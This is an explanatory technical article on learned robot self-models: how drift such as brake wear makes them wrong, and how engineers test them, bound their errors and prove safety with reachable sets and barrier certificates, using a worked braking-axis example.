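# Learned robot self-models in physical control: verifying them, detecting drift and falling back safely

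## What a robot self-model is and how it goes wrong

A robot self-model predicts the shape, position or motion of the robot's own body from the commands the robot receives. Engineers can write one by hand from design drawings and the laws of mechanics, or have a program fit one to recordings of past commands and the movements that followed. The controller uses the model to predict what a movement will do. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) explains that this lets the robot compare the outcomes of several possible movements without carrying any of them out. But because the controller relies on a prediction instead of a trial, if the body has changed since the model was built, the controller chooses a movement for an outcome that will not happen.

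*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes self-modelling as an extension of classical system identification, an older branch of control engineering that estimates a machine's equations from its measured inputs and outputs. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory built an arm that learned its own shape in about three hours, goes further and calls self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022). The control problem is the same whether or not he is right. For an engineer, a self-model is a function whose outputs anyone can check by measuring distances and times.

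### Kinematic and dynamic self-models

A kinematic self-model gives the position of each body part for a given set of joint angles. For a flat arm with two links of lengths l₁ and l₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, the hand's horizontal distance from the shoulder is l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂). Real arms have more joints and move in three dimensions, but the calculation has the same form. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) explains the usual convention, in which four numbers per link, two lengths and two angles, describe each joint's position and orientation relative to the one before it. These numbers define a transformation for each link, and the software computes the hand's position by putting in the measured joint angles and multiplying the transformations in order from base to hand.

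Hoffmann separates the long-term body model, such as the link lengths, from the body state, which is the current posture. The distinction matters for safety because one bad angle reading spoils only one prediction, while a wrong link length or a shifted joint zero spoils every prediction until somebody corrects it. If the shoulder of an arm with a 1 m reach is off by one degree, the outstretched hand is about 17 mm from its predicted position.

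A robot that works among obstacles needs to know where its whole body is, not just its hand, because an elbow can hit something too. The kinematic model of Chen and colleagues therefore takes a set of joint angles and any point in space, and returns the distance from that point to the robot's surface, with zero meaning contact. It does not include masses, forces or times, so it can be used to find the postures in which an arm would touch a wall, but not to predict whether a moving arm can stop before it gets there.

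That takes a dynamic self-model, which predicts how the body moves under given motor commands:

predicted next state = f(state, command)

The state usually consists of the joints' positions and speeds, and the command is a motor torque or a requested speed. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, call such a function a forward model and point out that the same motor signal no longer produces a successful grasp once the arm's shape or muscles change. To predict further ahead, the controller feeds each predicted state back into f, so any error in f accumulates from step to step.

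*Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) predicts the next state from recent states, recent commands and a third input, the damage. The model takes in a stretch of history because the effects of damage often spread over several time steps. An ordinary self-model also depends on the body's condition, but that condition is fixed at whatever it was when the engineers collected their data.

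### Where the model sits in the control loop

A controller that plans with a dynamic self-model repeats five steps, often many times a second:

1. Sense: the sensors measure the current joint positions and speeds.
2. Predict: the software runs f on that state for each of several candidate commands.
3. Choose: the controller takes the command with the best predicted result among those that keep within the limits.
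4. Act: the motors carry out the command.
5. Measure: the sensors record what the body did, and the software can compare this with the prediction.

The residual is the difference between what the model predicted and what the sensors then measured. On a healthy robot it is small and looks like noise.

Fresh measurements let the controller correct for many model errors. If the arm has moved slightly less than f predicted, the next cycle starts from the measured position and commands a little more movement. This feedback is why many robots work well with rather poor models. It fails when a decision commits the robot before measurements can reveal the error, as when a heavy axis must start to brake at a certain point or a walking robot has already shifted its weight onto one leg.

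Some robots have no explicit self-model. A learned control policy can map sensor readings directly to commands. Avtges and colleagues note that methods that adapt such a policy directly can do very well on a well-defined task. The advantage of an explicit model of the body is that general-purpose planning and control methods can use it, and its predictions can be compared with measurements.

### Why engineers learn the model from data

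Nguyen-Tuong and Peters (2011), in *Model learning for robot control*, contrast the hand-made models of classical robotics, which are based on human insight into physics, with models that a robot generates from its own data. Hand-made models usually treat the robot as rigid bodies joined by ideal hinges. *Action-Conditional Recurrent Kalman Networks For Forward and Inverse Dynamics Learning* (2020) uses such a model of a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, as its baseline. The model has 50 parameters but omits motor behaviour, the flexing of joints and links, and stiction, the extra force needed to start a resting joint moving. Rigid-body equations do worse for a second arm, the cable-driven Barrett WAM, because its cables vary in stiffness and length.

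Soft robots are even harder to model because their actuators have no fixed material constants. According to Avtges and colleagues, the material properties vary with posture, payload and temperature, and two actuators from the same 3D print can differ noticeably. Chen and colleagues observe that even rigid robots may lack accurate design files once wear, damage and repair have altered them.

Learned models are harder to diagnose, though. In a hand-made model, each parameter corresponds to something physical, such as the length of the left forearm, so an engineer who finds a discrepancy knows which part to inspect. A neural network's parameters have no such correspondence. A learned model that is never updated also goes out of date, just as a drawing does. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most humanoid control software is trained offline and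 then stays frozen while the body keeps changing.

### What makes the model wrong

Drift is any change, sudden or gradual, that makes a once accurate self-model wrong about the robot's current body. The most common causes affect different parts of the model's prediction.

| Cause | What changes | What the model then gets wrong | Typical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | Friction alters, brakes weaken, play opens between gear teeth | How far a joint moves and how soon it stops | Gradual |
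| Weakened motor | Less torque for the same command | Acceleration and braking | Gradual with age, sudden with an electrical fault |
| Payload | Mass and balance of the arm | Acceleration, braking, sag under load | Sudden, at pick-up or release |
| Bent link | Geometry | Position of everything beyond the bend | Sudden, after a collision |
| Miscalibration | Zero point of a joint sensor, or the assumed place of a camera | Position, by a steady offset | Sudden after maintenance, or a slow slip |
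| Delay | Time between command and motion, or between motion and reading | The moment at which things happen | Often intermittent, with computer or network load |
| Faulty sensor | The measured state | Everything, because a correct f receives a false input | Any |

Even a short delay matters, because a position reading that is 50 milliseconds old is off by 5 cm when the robot is moving at 1 m/s.

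None of these causes triggers an alert. Nguyen and colleagues remark that a robot cannot step outside its body to inspect it, because the body that changes also supplies the measurements that might reveal the change. Software agents often receive an error message when they fail, while a robot has to infer the failure from its own readings, starting from the effects. For instance, *RoboAda* (2026) describes a method that computes which command the original body would have needed to produce the motion just observed, and compares it with the command the controller sent.

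The kind of monitoring that can catch drift depends on how the drift unfolds over time. A snapped cable produces a large residual at once. A brake that loses a little force each week produces residuals hardly larger today than yesterday, so a monitor that looks for jumps will miss it. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, deliberately built a monitor of this kind. It compares each prediction error with the average of recent errors, so a slow rise in error also raises the average and sets off no alarm. Intermittent drift is also hard to catch, because a loose connector or an overheating motor driver may work perfectly during a technician's ten-minute test.

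How a robot fails depends partly on how its body is built. The lattice-like soft actuators of Avtges and colleagues keep working with several links cut, so they degrade gradually, whereas each gear, tendon or hinge in a rigid robot is a single point of failure.

The size of the drift also matters. Yang halved the actuator strength of a simulated two-legged walker to imitate motor wear. An agent that simply kept training, with its memory full of experience from the old body, averaged 173 in the later part of the test, against roughly 900 before the change. When Yang instead raised gravity by half, the same kind of agent recovered to its old score unaided. The results give some reason to think that continued training can correct for mild drift but not severe drift, though all the runs used one simulated walker and started from the same trained model.

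Yang's use of gravity as a substitute for a heavier load suggests that changes in the robot and changes in the world can look the same in the data. Nguyen and colleagues list them as separate reasons why a trained controller becomes outdated. A cart that takes too long to stop, for example, may have worn brakes or may be on a wet floor. The remedies differ because only the worn brakes would still be a problem once the cart reached a dry floor. A payload has features of both kinds of change, since it comes from outside but moves as part of the body while the robot holds it. Separating these effects seems to help. SplitAdapter, a humanoid controller that Nguyen and colleagues review, estimates the carried load separately from the remaining mismatch in the body's dynamics. With a 6 kg load, which was outside its training range, it completed 93.3% of its tasks, compared with 60% for a version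 that merged the two estimates.

### A braking axis

Suppose one axis of a robot moves a carriage along a rail at 1 m/s towards a limit that the carriage must not pass. Braking from speed v at constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the carriage travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The self-model contains a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², which was correct when the axis was new, and gives a stopping distance of 0.25 m.

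Wear then halves the real deceleration to 1 m/s², so the axis needs 0.5 m to stop. If the controller brakes with 0.4 m left to the limit, the model predicts a stop with 0.15 m to spare, but the axis crosses the limit at about 0.45 m/s and overshoots by 0.1 m. A controller that plans with the model's figures has no reason to brake that early. If it waits until only 0.25 m is left, the overshoot grows to 0.25 m.

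The worn brake would have caused no harm if the controller had used the correct deceleration and reduced the speed by about a tenth, to 0.89 m/s. From that speed, the axis stops within 0.4 m even at a deceleration of 1 m/s². But the wear could not be detected from the measurements before braking, because an axis moving at constant speed behaves the same with a good brake and a bad one. A residual appears only when braking starts. After 0.1 s, the model predicts 0.8 m/s and the sensor measures 0.9 m/s.

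### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish the fault, the error and the failure in such a sequence. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. On the braking axis, the lost braking force is the fault, the 0.25 m stored in the controller's memory is the error, and crossing the limit is the failure.

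A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error is latent until something detects it. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates dormancy with a logic gate that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If one input is stuck at 0, the output is wrong only when both inputs should be 1. Similarly, the weak brake affects the motion only when the axis brakes.

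Which term applies also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the scheme of Avizienis and colleagues, a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. Someone who repairs brakes would say that the weak brake has failed. For the axis as a whole, the weak brake is a fault, and the axis fails only when it passes the limit.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) puts error before fault, following ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a systems and software engineering vocabulary in which an error may be a human mistake and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. This order suits programming, where somebody makes a mistake and the code then contains it. The order used by Avizienis and colleagues is more useful for drift, because a part such as a brake can wear without anyone making a mistake.

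There is usually some time between the fault and the failure, and most of the engineering goes into using it. Before the axis enters service, engineers can test whether the modelled deceleration of 2 m/s² holds at every speed and load the axis will meet. They can also prove that the axis never passes its limit, provided that its deceleration stays above a stated value. If brake wear breaks that condition, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the machine. During operation, a monitor has to detect the drift from readings such as 0.9 m/s where the model predicts 0.8 m/s, and a more cautious controller has to take over while there is still enough rail to stop on. Afterwards, a person or program must relearn the body and change the modelled deceleration to 1 m/s², because until then the model will predict the same 0.25 m stopping distance at every approach to the limit.

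## Testing a learned model before it controls a robot

Engineers usually test a new self-model first on held-out data, which are recordings not used in training. The model predicts the next state from each recorded state and command, and the engineers average the errors; if the average is large, they have a good reason to collect more data. A small average is weaker evidence than it looks that the model is ready to control a robot, because a controller uses the model to predict many steps ahead instead of one, and picks its own commands instead of taking them from a recording.

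The average error can also hide the errors that matter most. If the carriage on the braking axis spent only 2% of its recorded time braking, a model that predicts steady motion perfectly but braking badly will still score well, because its average error is only one-fiftieth of its error during braking.

### How small errors grow

A short recurrence shows how quickly errors accumulate over a long prediction. Let eₖ be the error after k steps and ε the largest error that the model adds in one step. Let L be the most by which one step can multiply a difference between two starting states. Then

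eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying this k times gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is kε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth in the shorter form εLᵏ/(L − 1) and calls it the compounding-error problem. If ε is 1 mm and the prediction runs for 50 steps, the bound is just under 10 mm for L = 0.9, 50 mm for L = 1 and about 1.16 m for L = 1.1. These are upper limits, and real errors may partly cancel. A body that settles by itself damps the errors, while a balancing robot can amplify them.

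The braking axis shows that a one-step error can look harmless. Suppose a model assumes a deceleration of 2 m/s², but the brake delivers only 1 m/s². With a time step of 0.01 s, the model's first prediction is wrong by only 0.01 m/s in speed and 0.05 mm in position. After 50 steps, the model predicts that the carriage has stopped, but the real carriage is still moving at 0.5 m/s and is 125 mm further along. The position error has grown 2,500-fold because the speed error added at each step affects all later positions.

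Researchers have tried to avoid the problem in two ways. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a model to output the result of a whole sequence of commands in a single prediction. Others predict only a few steps ahead. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) points out that short predictions lose much of the benefit of having a model. They would be useless for the axis, because predicting 0.1 s ahead cannot show whether a 0.5 s stop will end before the limit.

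### Why a planner finds the optimistic errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 candidate commands that all have the same true cost, and the model's cost estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. If the planner chooses the command with the lowest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true cost, even though the model has no average bias. This effect is called model exploitation, and it occurs because a search for the lowest predicted cost favours commands whose cost the model underestimates.

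On the braking axis, a planner that minimises travel time starts braking at the last point from which the model predicts the carriage will stop before the limit. If the model overestimates the stopping distance, the carriage brakes early and loses a fraction of a second, but an underestimate makes it cross the limit.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, work out how much this can cost. Let T be the true cost of a plan, P its predicted cost, and g the largest difference between the two over all the plans that the planner considers. The planner executes plan a, which has the lowest predicted cost, although plan b has the lowest true cost. Then

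T(a) ≤ P(a) + g ≤ P(b) + g ≤ T(b) + 2g

The middle step holds because a has the lowest predicted cost. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2g worse than the best one. But g is a maximum over the plans considered, and some of those plans lead to states that are not in the recordings, so an average over the recordings does not bound g.

The same group trained world models, which predict how a robot and its surroundings will change after an action, and used them to plan in a simulated pushing task. Three training runs with the same objective ended with validation losses within about 8% of each other, but the planner succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of its attempts. Across all the runs, validation loss had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024). A score that compared predicted with actual motion on the states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success. These figures are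 rough because there were only three runs per setting. When You and colleagues used the motion score to choose between models, the results were no better than when they chose by measured success.

A small replication by Singh (2026), *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, supports this. It compared three versions of a world model that steers a point through a door between two simulated rooms, with one-step errors that differed by a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random commands did. Singh used a toy task and one training seed per version, so the result doesn't show that inaccuracy helps, but it is a reason to test a model's planning rather than choose it by one-step error alone.

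### From recordings to supervised operation

A sensible test sequence goes from easy, harmless tests to demanding, risky ones, starting with the held-out recordings and moving through multi-step prediction, simulation with varied body parameters, hardware tests and supervised operation. The team should write down the goals, time limits and pass criteria before it begins. In Singh's tests, success fell from 84% to 8% when only the method of setting goals changed and the fifty episodes, model and planner stayed the same. The team should also check the measuring code. One normalisation layer in Singh's network inflated the reported validation loss by a factor of up to 300, so runs whose training loss was flat or falling looked like failures.

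For the held-out test, engineers should set aside whole recordings, preferably from different days. If they pick random moments instead, nearly every test moment has a neighbour a few milliseconds away in the training data, and the model can score well by interpolating. They should also report error separately for braking, acceleration and steady motion.

In the multi-step test, the model starts from a recorded state, receives the recorded commands and predicts the results without further measurements. The prediction has to last as long as the longest action the controller cannot cancel. A stop from 1 m/s takes 0.5 s with a good brake and 1 s with a half-worn one, so a test for this axis should cover at least a second. The results of recorded commands are still easier to predict than those of the commands a planner will choose, so engineers should also run the planner, save its plans with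 their predicted results, and compare those predictions with what happens in a simulator or on the machine.

In simulation, the team can easily change the robot's body and find out how much change the controller can tolerate. If the controller begins to brake 0.4 m before the limit at 1 m/s, the carriage stops in time as long as it decelerates by at least 1.25 m/s². With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the carriage travels 5 cm before the brake acts, which raises the required deceleration to 1.43 m/s². A brake that has weakened to 1.3 m/s² is therefore strong enough unless there is also a delay, so varying several parameters at once can reveal failures that varying one would miss. However, these tests cover only the effects that somebody programmed into the simulator.

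Hardware tests can expose the rest, provided that they cover the permitted loads, speeds and temperatures in combination. A brake force of 40 N slows a 20 kg carriage at 2 m/s², but only at 1 m/s² when the carriage holds a 20 kg load. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, and some brakes lose force as they heat up. Three loads, three speeds and three temperatures make 27 combinations, which takes 270 runs at ten runs per combination. The heaviest, fastest and hottest combination deserves more runs than the others, but a learned model can also be wrong in the middle of the range, where errors are less expected. During these tests, engineers can set the software limit well short of the real one and put a buffer behind it, so that an overshoot does no damage.

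Supervised operation can begin with the learned model making predictions while the old controller drives the robot. The team then compares the predictions with measurements from ordinary work, including loads and sequences that were not in any test plan. When the new controller takes over, it should start at reduced speed with a person at the stop button. That person offers little protection on a fast axis, because the carriage travels 1 m during a one-second reaction, twice its stopping distance with a worn brake. The buffer and an independent limit switch must still provide the protection. The team should count every intervention as a failure in its statistics, even if nothing broke.

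### A model that missed the change in friction

A world model can predict motion that looks plausible and still miss a change in the physics. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, built a test for this weakness. They call a prediction kinematic if it merely continues the present positions and speeds, and dynamic if it also reflects mass, friction and contact. Their measure, the imagined kinematic consistency error, compares each predicted state with a simple extrapolation from the state before it:

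error = average of |predicted next state − extrapolated next state|²

For a simulated two-legged walker, the test used the height and vertical speed of the torso. The extrapolation adds speed times 25 milliseconds to the height and leaves the speed unchanged. Real walking departs from this extrapolation whenever a foot strikes the ground or slips. A low value therefore doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that only extrapolated would score exactly zero. The test checks whether the value changes when the physics changes.

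The team trained DreamerV3, a widely used world model, on the walker and then set the floor friction to 13 levels from 0.1 to 1.7 times normal. At each level they collected 20 trajectories from the simulator and 20 from the model, each lasting 64 time steps, or 1.6 s. The model received the first five observations from the altered floor and predicted the rest.

The trained walking policy broke down on slippery floors, where its reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. The model's error measure hardly changed, with the highest average only 1.32 times the lowest. On a log-log plot against friction, the measure's slope was −0.009 (95% interval −0.096 to 0.082) for the model's trajectories and −0.220 (−0.301 to −0.142) for the simulator's. The simulator's slope means that the measure falls by about 40% when friction increases tenfold. Both sets of trajectories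 responded when the team added noise to the joint readings, so the model was sensitive to some changes.

The model's measure may have stayed flat because it had trained only at normal friction and never had a chance to learn what a slippery floor does. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another model on the full range of friction. Its measure also stayed flat, while the simulator's kept a clear slope of −0.114. However, the interval for the difference between those two slopes includes zero, so this control is only suggestive.

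The history of only five observations is a more serious limit. It covers 125 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the walker's gait, and may contain too little evidence of the friction. Similarly, when the braking axis moves at constant speed, the history may contain too little evidence of the load. Engineers who adapt the test should therefore include some braking in the model's history. They can then increase the load in steps and check that the predicted stopping distance increases as well. The published result comes from one simulated walker and one family of models, so it shows that the blind spot can occur, but not how common it is.

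### Using the model only where it is accurate

If a model is accurate only in some conditions, the planner can stay within that region. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe model exploitation as a gap between the reward a controller earns in the model and the lower reward it earns on the robot. The bound on that gap grows with the length of the prediction and with the worst model error in the region the planner uses. Shortening the prediction reduces the bound but makes the controller short-sighted, so they restrict the region instead.

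Since nobody knows the model's true error everywhere, researchers estimate it with an ensemble of neural networks trained on resampled versions of the same data. The networks' predictions tend to agree near the training data and disagree far from it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which introduced the idea, illustrated this with a pendulum whose equations are known. Disagreement was low in the same regions where the model's error was low. A newer method cuts off a predicted trajectory if the disagreement at any step exceeds a threshold. It also cuts the trajectory off when the total uncertainty across steps exceeds a second threshold, because many small errors can spoil a long prediction.

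In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used this approach to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, to drive around a track after 11 minutes of real experience. The robot averaged 0.5 m/s, against 0.15 m/s for the existing controller that had supplied the first minute of data. The result comes from a single training run, and the older controller was not designed for racing. The experiment shows that a restricted model can be good enough to learn from, but it did not test how often the robot crashes.

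*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to safety. Its filter passes a command only if all predicted outcomes stay within both the safety limits and the accurately modelled region. The mathematical guarantee assumes the model has negligible bias inside that region.

Ensemble agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy for models that compress camera images into an internal state. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested such models on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Over 50-step predictions, the error in the body's position kept growing while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low or became low again. The predictions drifted towards familiar internal states, and the predicted rewards were too high.

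Agreement within an ensemble also fails to reveal a worn brake, whatever the type of model. The carriage still approaches at 1 m/s and receives the same braking command, so the inputs look just like the training data. Because every network learned from the brake before it wore, they will all predict a deceleration of 2 m/s².

### An error bound from 99 stops

Engineers also need to know how far to trust a prediction in metres. Split conformal prediction turns past errors into such a margin, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. For the braking axis it works as follows:

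1. Train the model and then freeze it.
2. Carry out 99 stops that played no part in the training.
3. For each stop, subtract the predicted stopping distance from the measured one. Only positive errors are dangerous, so keep the sign.
4. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest.
5. Add that error to every future prediction.

The 95% guarantee follows from ranking the next stop's error among the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new stop from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is no larger than the 95th smallest old error exactly when it takes one of the first 95 places, which has a probability of 95/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

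For n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the same argument sets the bound at the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting up from the smallest. A 95% bound needs at least 19 stops, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest error. A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 stops.

If the 95th smallest error is 0.03 m, adding it to the predicted 0.25 m gives a bound of 0.28 m. A controller that starts braking 0.28 m before the limit may still cross it in about one stop in 20. This is far too often for a hard limit, though it might be acceptable for a soft one, such as a preferred parking position.

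The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration stops and over the conditions in which the axis works. With a particular set of 99 stops, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by a couple of percentage points. Coverage at a particular load can differ by more. For example, if the bound holds in 99% of light stops but only 75% of heavy ones, and one stop in six is heavy, overall coverage is still 95%. Engineers can deal with this by calibrating separately at the heaviest load.

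The condition that nothing distinguishes the new stop from the old ones is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent stops under constant conditions satisfy it, but 99 stops on a cold morning followed by one on a hot afternoon do not. It also fails if the 99 earlier readings all come from a single stop, because neighbouring readings share the same error.

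The planner can break exchangeability too. If the old controller made the calibration stops, the new planner will tend to choose different ones, where the model underestimates the stopping distance. The calibration stops should therefore come from the planner that will drive the axis. The error should also be measured on the quantity the decision depends on, here the whole stopping distance. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) calibrate the predicted chance that a camera-steered car will stay on its track. They report that compounding errors in long forecasts distort the estimated risk.

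Drift breaks exchangeability because it makes new errors differ from old ones. With the half-worn brake, every full-speed stop overruns the prediction by 0.25 m, more than eight times the margin of 0.03 m. A bound that used to hold 95% of the time now almost never holds at that speed, even though it was calculated correctly. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the bound as new errors arrive, can respond only after some of those errors have occurred.

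### What 300 successful trials can show

Suppose the axis completes 300 test stops without once crossing its limit. Let p be the probability of failure in a single stop. If the stops are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

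For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 successful stops and no failures, the limit is about 1%. If the true failure probability were 1% or more, 300 successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 stops. To get back to 1%, the team needs roughly 474 stops in total, with no second failure. If the engineers change the software in response, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

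Demonstrating a very low failure probability takes many trials. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 stops, the axis would need to complete 30,000 stops without a failure. At one stop per minute, that takes about three weeks of continuous testing, and the brake may wear enough in that time that the hardware is no longer in the condition it was in when the test began.

Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. If the axis fails once in 10,000 stops, 300 random trials have a 97% chance of missing the fault. It helps to know which conditions cause failures. Suppose that failures occur only with a heavy load on a hot brake, and that this combination occurs in one stop in a hundred. Then 300 successful stops under those conditions limit the failure probability there to 1%, and the overall probability to about one in 10,000. This works only if the testers have identified the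 right conditions and know how often they occur.

Three hundred successful stops with the same load, speed and temperature are good evidence about that combination but almost none about others. If the brake delivered 2 m/s² in every trial, for example, the results give no evidence about how the same axis will stop once its brake delivers only 1 m/s². Formal proofs can cover every state within their assumptions, including states that no trial has reached. Reliability targets usually count failures per hour, so the per-stop figure also has to be combined with how often the robot stops.

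## Proving safety and checking the proof's assumptions during operation

A safety proof covers every state in a region if the model and its error bound hold there. Suppose engineers model the braking axis as decelerating at 2 m/s² with an error of up to 10%, so they assume that its deceleration always lies between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². They can then prove that a carriage moving at any speed up to 1 m/s stops in time if it starts to brake at least 0.3 m before the limit. No series of trials could establish this for every speed. But the proof assumes that the brake delivers at least 1.8 m/s². Evidence for that has to come from measurements, which must continue during operation because brakes wear.

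### Reachable sets

The reachable set contains every state that a system can get to from given starting states X₀ while its commands and disturbances stay within stated bounds:

R(t) = {x(t) : x(0) in X₀, all commands and disturbances within bounds up to time t}

If R(t) contains no unsafe state at any time t, the system is safe. Software can seldom compute R(t) exactly, so it usually computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does R(t). If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because those states may lie outside R(t).

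The axis is simple enough for an exact answer. From 1 m/s, a constant deceleration a gives a stopping distance of 1/(2a):

- shortest: 1/(2 × 2.2) = 0.227 m
- longest: 1/(2 × 1.8) = 0.278 m

If the deceleration fluctuates between the two bounds, the stopping distance lies between these two figures, because losing a small amount of speed dv takes a distance of v·dv/a, which is greatest when a is smallest. The carriage therefore travels between 0.227 m and 0.278 m after the brake takes hold, leaving at least 22 mm of the 0.3 m. The same calculation gives the reachable speeds during the stop. After 0.1 s, the carriage must be moving at between 0.78 and 0.82 m/s.

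With the half-worn brake, which delivers only 1 m/s², the carriage crosses the limit at 0.63 m/s and stops 0.2 m beyond it. The premise is false, so the proof does not apply to this machine. The same is true if the brake falls only slightly short of the premise. At 1.7 m/s² the carriage would stop after 0.294 m, just short of the limit, but the proof would not guarantee this. The premises must also include timing, because a delay of 50 milliseconds would raise the longest stopping distance to 0.328 m, and the carriage could cross the limit even with a good brake.

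### The best that any controller could do

The calculation above assumed that the controller brakes. In general, a controller chooses among many commands, and engineers want to know whether any of them would still avoid an accident. The safety value function V answers this with one number per state, the worst future margin under the best available action:

V(x) = max over commands of [ min over disturbances and future times of margin(x(t)) ]

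The margin is some measure of distance from danger that becomes negative in an unsafe state. For the axis, it is the distance d left to the limit. The best action is to brake at once, and the worst disturbance is the weakest permitted brake, so

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2 × 1.8)

At 1 m/s with 0.4 m left, the controller calculates V as 0.122 m, which would let it wait a little before braking. If the real deceleration is 1 m/s², however, the true value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 m, and no command can keep the carriage inside the limit.

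For most machines, nobody can write V as a formula. A program can compute it on a grid of states by setting each value to the smaller of the present margin and the best guaranteed value one step later, and repeating until the values stop changing. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the two variables of the axis, 10¹² for six variables, and 10²⁸ for a seven-joint arm, which has seven positions and seven speeds.

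### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate makes it unnecessary to find the best action. Somebody proposes a function B of the state, and a verifier only has to check that B satisfies certain conditions. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use a version for machines that obey dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Every state with B(x) ≥ 0 must be safe, and in each of these states some permitted command must satisfy

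∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with its input. B may therefore fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and may not fall at all at zero. A machine that starts with B ≥ 0 and always receives commands that satisfy the inequality keeps B ≥ 0 and stays safe. A safety filter can test each command against the inequality before passing it on.

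For the axis, the value function can serve as the barrier. With B = d − v²/(2 × 1.8) and a real deceleration a, braking changes B at the rate

dB/dt = v(a/1.8 − 1)

This is zero or positive whenever a is at least 1.8 m/s². When a is 1 m/s², it is −0.44v, so B falls below zero even though the controller is braking as hard as it can.

Another version of the barrier certificate allows for random disturbances. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use it with the opposite sign, so that high values of B mean danger:

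1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(x₀), the value of B at the start. If the process is stopped as soon as B reaches 1, and this happens with probability p, the expected final value of B is at least p. Condition 3 prevents that expected value from rising above B(x₀), so p is at most B(x₀).

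One of Cao and colleagues' test systems is small enough to check by hand. Its state is a single number x, which follows xₖ₊₁ = (0.5 + 1.5ξ)·xₖ·(1 − xₖ²), where ξ is a new random number between −1 and 1 at each step. The state is safe while x is between −1 and 1. The proposed barrier is B = x². Because the square of the random factor averages exactly 1, the expected change in B is x²(1 − x²)² − x² = −x⁴(2 − x²), which is never positive in the safe region. A run that starts at x = 0.4 therefore has at most a 16% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

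### Checking a neural network over a whole region

Finding a barrier is harder than checking one. Vertovec and colleagues point out that sum-of-squares programming, a standard method, generally requires the dynamics, commands and barrier to be polynomials. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as B. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so the network is only a candidate until a verifier proves that the conditions also hold between those states.

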